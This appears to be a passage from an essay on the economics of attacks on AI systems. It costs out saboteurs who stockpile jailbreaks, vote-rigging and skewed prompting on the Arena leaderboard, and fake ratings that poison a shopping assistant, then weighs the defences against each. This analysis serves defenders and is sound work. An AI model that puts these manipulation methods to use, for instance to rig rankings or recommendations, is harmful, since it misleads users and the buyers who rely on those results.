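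An attacker who wanted people to lose faith in an AI assistant might also save a working exploit, waiting until hospitals rely on the assistant. Until then, the developer would see no attacks, just as if someone were saving a jailbreak for a more profitable model. But the saboteur would have no interest in a bug bounty that might tempt the profit-seeker to sell.

The suppressive adversary will still leave the system alone if causing a collapse costs more than the welfare the collapse would destroy. But making the system more useful also makes attacking it more attractive, so a safeguard that deters this adversary today may not be enough once more people depend on the system.

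The model offers a way to think about motives and is not based on data. Hirota presents the adversary as an idealised type, not a description of any real person or state. A real one would also be hard to recognise, because a system can stay fragile for years without anyone keeping it that way. The paper gives the example of a social media company that earns more when its users argue. The company might behave much like a suppressive adversary, but it would be doing so for revenue, so the ordinary profit limit still applies.

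Applying the model to a real attacker requires putting the attacker's costs and other people's losses in the same units, but nobody has measured how many dollars a saboteur would give up to cause a dollar of harm. It also requires adding a budget, since the model puts no limit on what the attacker can pay. That budget might grow, because an attacker who waits for the system to become more valuable can save money in the meantime.

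## Change the terms and work the whole estimate

A developer can change most of the terms in the estimate, though not what a saboteur wants. It can make an attack harder, shorten the time for which an exploit works, make success less valuable to the attacker, or reduce the harm a successful attack does. Each of these measures also burdens honest users, sometimes too much to be justified.

### What each defence changes, and what honest users pay

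Charging for each use raises the attacker's cost, but it can also drive away honest users, which makes the attack easier. Suppose a leaderboard has 200,000 honest votes and a company needs 5,000 false ones to reach the rank it wants. A fee of 10 cents a vote would cost the company $500 and honest voters $20,000. Many honest voters would stop voting. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of manipulation needed to move a model grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. If half the honest voters left, the company would need only about 2,500 false votes and would pay $250.

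Identity verification burdens attackers more than honest users, because an honest person needs one identity and an attacker may need hundreds. Most people already have an email address or phone number they can log in with. But some won't vote, or won't ask the questions they care about, if they have to identify themselves. The remaining votes may then be a less accurate measure of what most people prefer.

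Faster detection and patching shorten an exploit's life and so reduce its value to a thief. Schechter and Smith add that detection tools work best when attackers can't get a copy to practise against, as they can with any tool on sale. But tools built for a single company cost more. With closer monitoring, the developer also examines more of its honest users' conversations and sometimes suspends the wrong account.

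A developer can also remove what an attacker stands to gain. Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, attacked an assistant that could look up 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. Blocking access to those records cut the simulated loss by about 94%, from $313,000 to roughly $19,000. Filtering the assistant's answers cut it by only about $1,500. The researchers assumed that each defence cost $30,000, so blocking access saved almost $10 for each dollar spent and the filter saved 5 cents. But they simulated access control by blocking everybody, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real system would turn away people who need the records for their work.

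Leaderboards could shrink the prize by publishing groups of models with similar scores instead of exact ranks. A company would then gain nothing by moving from second place to first if both places were in the top group, but a company whose model was just below that group would gain more by getting into it. Readers would lose some detail.

Limiting how far one source can move a score reduces the loss from a successful attack. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the leaderboard lists a model only after it has collected at least 1,000 votes, so a few dozen false votes can't decide a new model's rank by themselves. This minimum also makes honest developers wait longer for a result. Capping each voter's influence can mean that a careful expert who rates 500 answers counts for no more than someone who rates ten.

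### A leaderboard before and after its defences

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurements of how such defences change an attacker's costs. The researchers studied Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which shows visitors two answers without naming the models and ranks the models by the visitors' votes. Hiding the names matters because anyone who can recognise a model's answers can vote for it every time. The researchers simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes, rather than attacking the live site, and assumed the attacker could recognise the chosen model 95% of the time.

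They calculated the cost of an attack as

accounts × price of an account + actions × price of an action + preparation

where an action is a vote or a submitted prompt. Without defences, the attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing. That leaves the preparation, which the researchers put at no more than $440. This covers fees for using the models but no labour, and two days' work at $100 an hour would add $1,600. It was also never the price of attacking the real site. As Huang and colleagues note, Chatbot Arena already had protection against bots, limits on use and checks for malicious users before they began, and it was adding logins and further tests to block automated voters.

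One defence they propose is to reject reused prompts or give them less weight. The attacker then has to repeat part of the preparation for each new prompt, which costs about $2.20 each time. The effect on the total cost depends on whether the rule covers every prompt submitted or only those that lead to a vote. The attacker submits far more prompts than votes, because the site picks models at random and most comparisons don't include the attacker's target.

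| Move in the ranking | False votes | Cost at $2.20 a vote | Prompts submitted | Cost at $2.20 a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | $1,500 | 45,000 | $99,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | $6,900 | 206,000 | $453,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | $840 | 24,000 | $53,000 |

Moving from second place to first therefore costs between $1,500 and $99,000 with the defence, up from $440. Even the higher figure might not deter a company that expects first place to help it raise millions from investors. The $2.20 will also fall if models become cheaper to use. It may hardly apply to developers, who have the strongest motive to attack, because they can recognise their own models' answers much more easily than outsiders can. The defence would also reduce the weight of honest users' votes, because many of them ask the same everyday questions.

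Limits on each account force an attacker to buy more accounts, like the company in the earlier example that needed 500. Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could set the limit at the median for honest users, but half of honest users would then want to do more than the limit allows.

The researchers also tested a way to detect false voters by comparing each person's votes with the preferences of past users. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favourite model wasn't involved, but missed those who copied the public ranking then. To catch these attackers too, the researchers proposed publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that copying it would be detectable. Altering the ranking more caught more attackers but made it less accurate for honest readers. The test flags anyone whose votes would be that unusual less than 1% of the time for an honest voter. If the site applied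 it once to each of the 477,000 people in the data, and all of them were honest, it would wrongly flag almost 5,000.

Huang and colleagues say that these defences can't stop an attacker who can afford to hire many real people to vote. When they wrote, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings, though votes from hired people would be hard to notice. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in simulation that hundreds of false votes could be enough to raise a model's rank.

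Fleisig and colleagues later described two other ways to change a model's rank, and they know of no defence in use against either. A company can enter extra models that change its rivals' scores, or its supporters can keep asking about subjects on which its model does well. In the second case every vote may be honest, so checks on voters would not detect it. In a dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, the two methods together raised one model by 45 places.

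Fleisig and colleagues tested a scoring rule meant to counter extra models by giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It cut the largest possible rise from 15 places to eight but slightly increased the average rise, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so it is useful if big jumps do most of the harm. The researchers suggest countering skewed questions by giving each subject or language equal weight. Each honest vote on a popular subject would then count for less, and an attacker could concentrate on a subject with few honest voters.

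### How much defence is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave the best-known limit on how much a company should spend to protect its information. They concluded that it should spend at most about 37% of the loss it would otherwise expect. If v is the chance of a break-in without further spending, S(z) the chance after spending z, and L the loss, then the company should choose the z that maximises

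[v − S(z)] × L − z

The 37% comes from the shape of S(z). Gordon and Loeb considered two families of curves. In one of them, each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. Let x be the expected loss that the first dollar prevents. The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss v × L, is then

ln(x) ÷ x

If x is 1 or less, the defence isn't worth buying. If x is 100, the defence is so effective that spending 4.6% of the expected loss is enough. The share of the expected loss worth spending is highest when x is e (about 2.72), where it reaches 1/e, or about 37%. Spending that much removes about 63% of the expected loss.

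The other family of curves has the same limit. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it applied to every reasonable curve, and Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it does not. If every dollar spent on a defence removes about $1.05 of expected loss until no risk is left, the company should buy all of it, at a cost of about 95% of the expected loss. Willemson found curves that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending up to 50%. When he relaxed one condition about smoothness, he found curves that justify spending arbitrarily close to 100%. Later proofs, cited in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022), show that the 37% limit holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A defence that achieves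 little until it is nearly complete can break that condition.

The limit also rests on assumptions about the company. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and assumed the company already had some security, so new spending had no fixed costs. They counted only the company's own losses. A developer that ignores its users' losses will spend too little, even if it applies the rule correctly.

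For AI proxies and safeguards, however, the most serious problem is that Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack constant. In their model, spending can make an attack less likely to succeed, but it can't deter anyone from trying.

An example shows how much difference this makes. A break-in would cost a company $400,000, and one attempt has a 50% chance of success. If the company spends z, the chance falls to

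0.5 ÷ (1 + z ÷ $100,000)

This is one of Gordon and Loeb's curves. With exactly one attempt, the expected loss is $200,000 and the best amount to spend is about $41,400, or 21% of that loss.

Suppose the attacker can choose how many attempts to make, at $1,000 each, for a gain of $5,000. Against the undefended system, two attempts are the most profitable choice. They have a 75% chance of success, so the company expects to lose $300,000. If the company spends the $41,400 that the Gordon-Loeb calculation recommends, the attacker still makes two attempts, and the expected loss is still about $233,000. If the company instead spends $150,000, more than three times as much, each attempt's chance of success falls to 20%. An attempt then brings in $1,000 on average, which only covers its cost, so the attacker has no reason to make one and the company's expected loss falls to zero.

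Ebel and Mitra analyse a smoother version of this contest and conclude that the best amount to spend is generally well above the Gordon-Loeb amount. They also find that a small change in the system's initial weakness can make the best amount jump, because spending on deterrence is worthwhile only if the company can afford enough of it.

Their model also tightens the effort cap. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a rational attacker never makes more than 37% of the attempts that the cap allows. With a gain of $10,000 and a cost of $100 an attempt, the cap is 100 attempts and the maximum is about 37. The attacker would make about six attempts if each had a 50% chance of success, 22 at 10%, and 37 at 2.7%, but none if the chance were below 1%. A developer that improves a weak safeguard may therefore see more attempts at first, even though the improvement is working.

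### One estimate from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. A shopping assistant learns from product ratings, and a seller whose product it recommends gains $2,000 a month. Changing the recommendation takes 1,000 fake ratings. At 50 cents each, they cost $500, which the seller recovers in about a week, so the attack is profitable.

Buyers who follow the bad recommendation lose $40,000 a month, mostly by paying for something that doesn't work. The loss ratio is $40,000 ÷ $2,000, or 20. If 50 sellers could each gain $2,000 a month this way, and none had a loss ratio above 20, buyers could lose at most $2 million a month.

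The developer decides that a product needs 10,000 ratings before its ratings affect the assistant. The attack now costs $5,000. A seller who expects the false recommendation to last one month would lose $3,000 and doesn't try. One who expects it to last three months would earn $6,000, a profit of $1,000. The break-even point is two and a half months.

The developer can deter the second seller too if it reliably finds and removes fake ratings within two months, since the seller could then gain at most $4,000. Faster detection alone would not have been enough when the attack cost $500, because two months of sales would still have left the seller with a profit of $3,500. Sellers also have to know about the faster detection, because one who wrongly expects to have three months will still attack.

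Under the new rule, an honest small company with 300 real ratings can no longer earn a recommendation, however good its product is. The developer could instead keep the threshold at 1,000 and count only ratings from people who bought the product through its own shop. If faking a purchase costs the seller $5 in fees and postage, 1,000 fake ratings again cost $5,000. Ratings from people who bought the product elsewhere would not count, but small sellers would have a better chance of being recommended.

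Either defence can stop working even if the assistant doesn't change. If an AI agent can produce ratings for 5 cents each, 10,000 of them cost $500, and the seller again recovers the cost within about a week. If a second shopping assistant starts learning from the same ratings and doubles the seller's gain, the seller breaks even in about five weeks instead of two and a half months.

Now replace the seller with a saboteur who has $6,000 and wants people to stop trusting the assistant.

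| Step | Seller | Saboteur with $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | $2,000 a month | No amount of money measures it |
| Cost of one attack | $500, then $5,000 | The same |
| Test | Will the gain exceed the cost? | Is $6,000 enough? |
| With 1,000 ratings needed | Attacks | Can attack 12 products |
| With 10,000 ratings needed | Attacks only if the gain will last more than 2.5 months | Can attack one product |
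| Buyers' loss | 20 times the seller's gain | $40,000 a month for each product, or more |

The break-even point and the loss ratio no longer apply, nor does the $2 million limit, which assumed attackers who sell something. The developer instead needs a bound based on the saboteur's budget. Stricter rules don't deter the saboteur, but they reduce the damage. With $6,000, the saboteur could cost buyers $480,000 a month when each product takes 1,000 ratings, but only $40,000 a month when each takes 10,000. To keep this saboteur out completely, the developer would have to require more than 12,000 ratings, and a donation could still give the saboteur enough money to buy them.

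Finding fake ratings within two months also still works, because it limits buyers' losses on one product to $80,000 whatever the attacker's motive. But that limit assumes losses of $40,000 a month, which came from a product that a seller chose for profit. A saboteur would look for the product on which bad advice does the most harm, such as a child's car seat, so the developer has to estimate that loss separately.

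### Questions for anyone who says an attack doesn't pay

A claim that an attack doesn't pay combines several estimates, and a mistake in any one of them can reverse it.

| Question | Sign that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| Whose gain did you count? | The figure covers one customer or one month, although the same exploit works on other customers or lasts longer. |
| What does the attacker have to pay for? | The estimate charges a skilled person's wage for work that an agent can do, or for discovering a method that is already public. |
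| Could the attacker get the same thing elsewhere? | The cost is for the best-defended model, and a cheaper substitute would do. |
| Did your testers adapt to the defence? | They ran a fixed list of attacks and stopped when the list ran out. |
| Could people use the system you tested? | The high cost comes from a version that refuses too many harmless requests to be worth using. |
| How much harm can an attacker do with the effort they can afford? | The answer gives a number of hours or dollars and never mentions harm. |
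| What do other people lose for each dollar the attacker gains? | The answer counts only the developer's loss, or uses an average that contains no severe cases. |
| Which attackers don't want money? | The answer is that they would make a loss. |
| How would you know if someone had already succeeded? | The only evidence is that nobody has noticed an attack. |
| How wrong could your numbers be before the attack pays? | Halving the price of effort reverses the conclusion, and nobody has checked that price since better agents appeared. |
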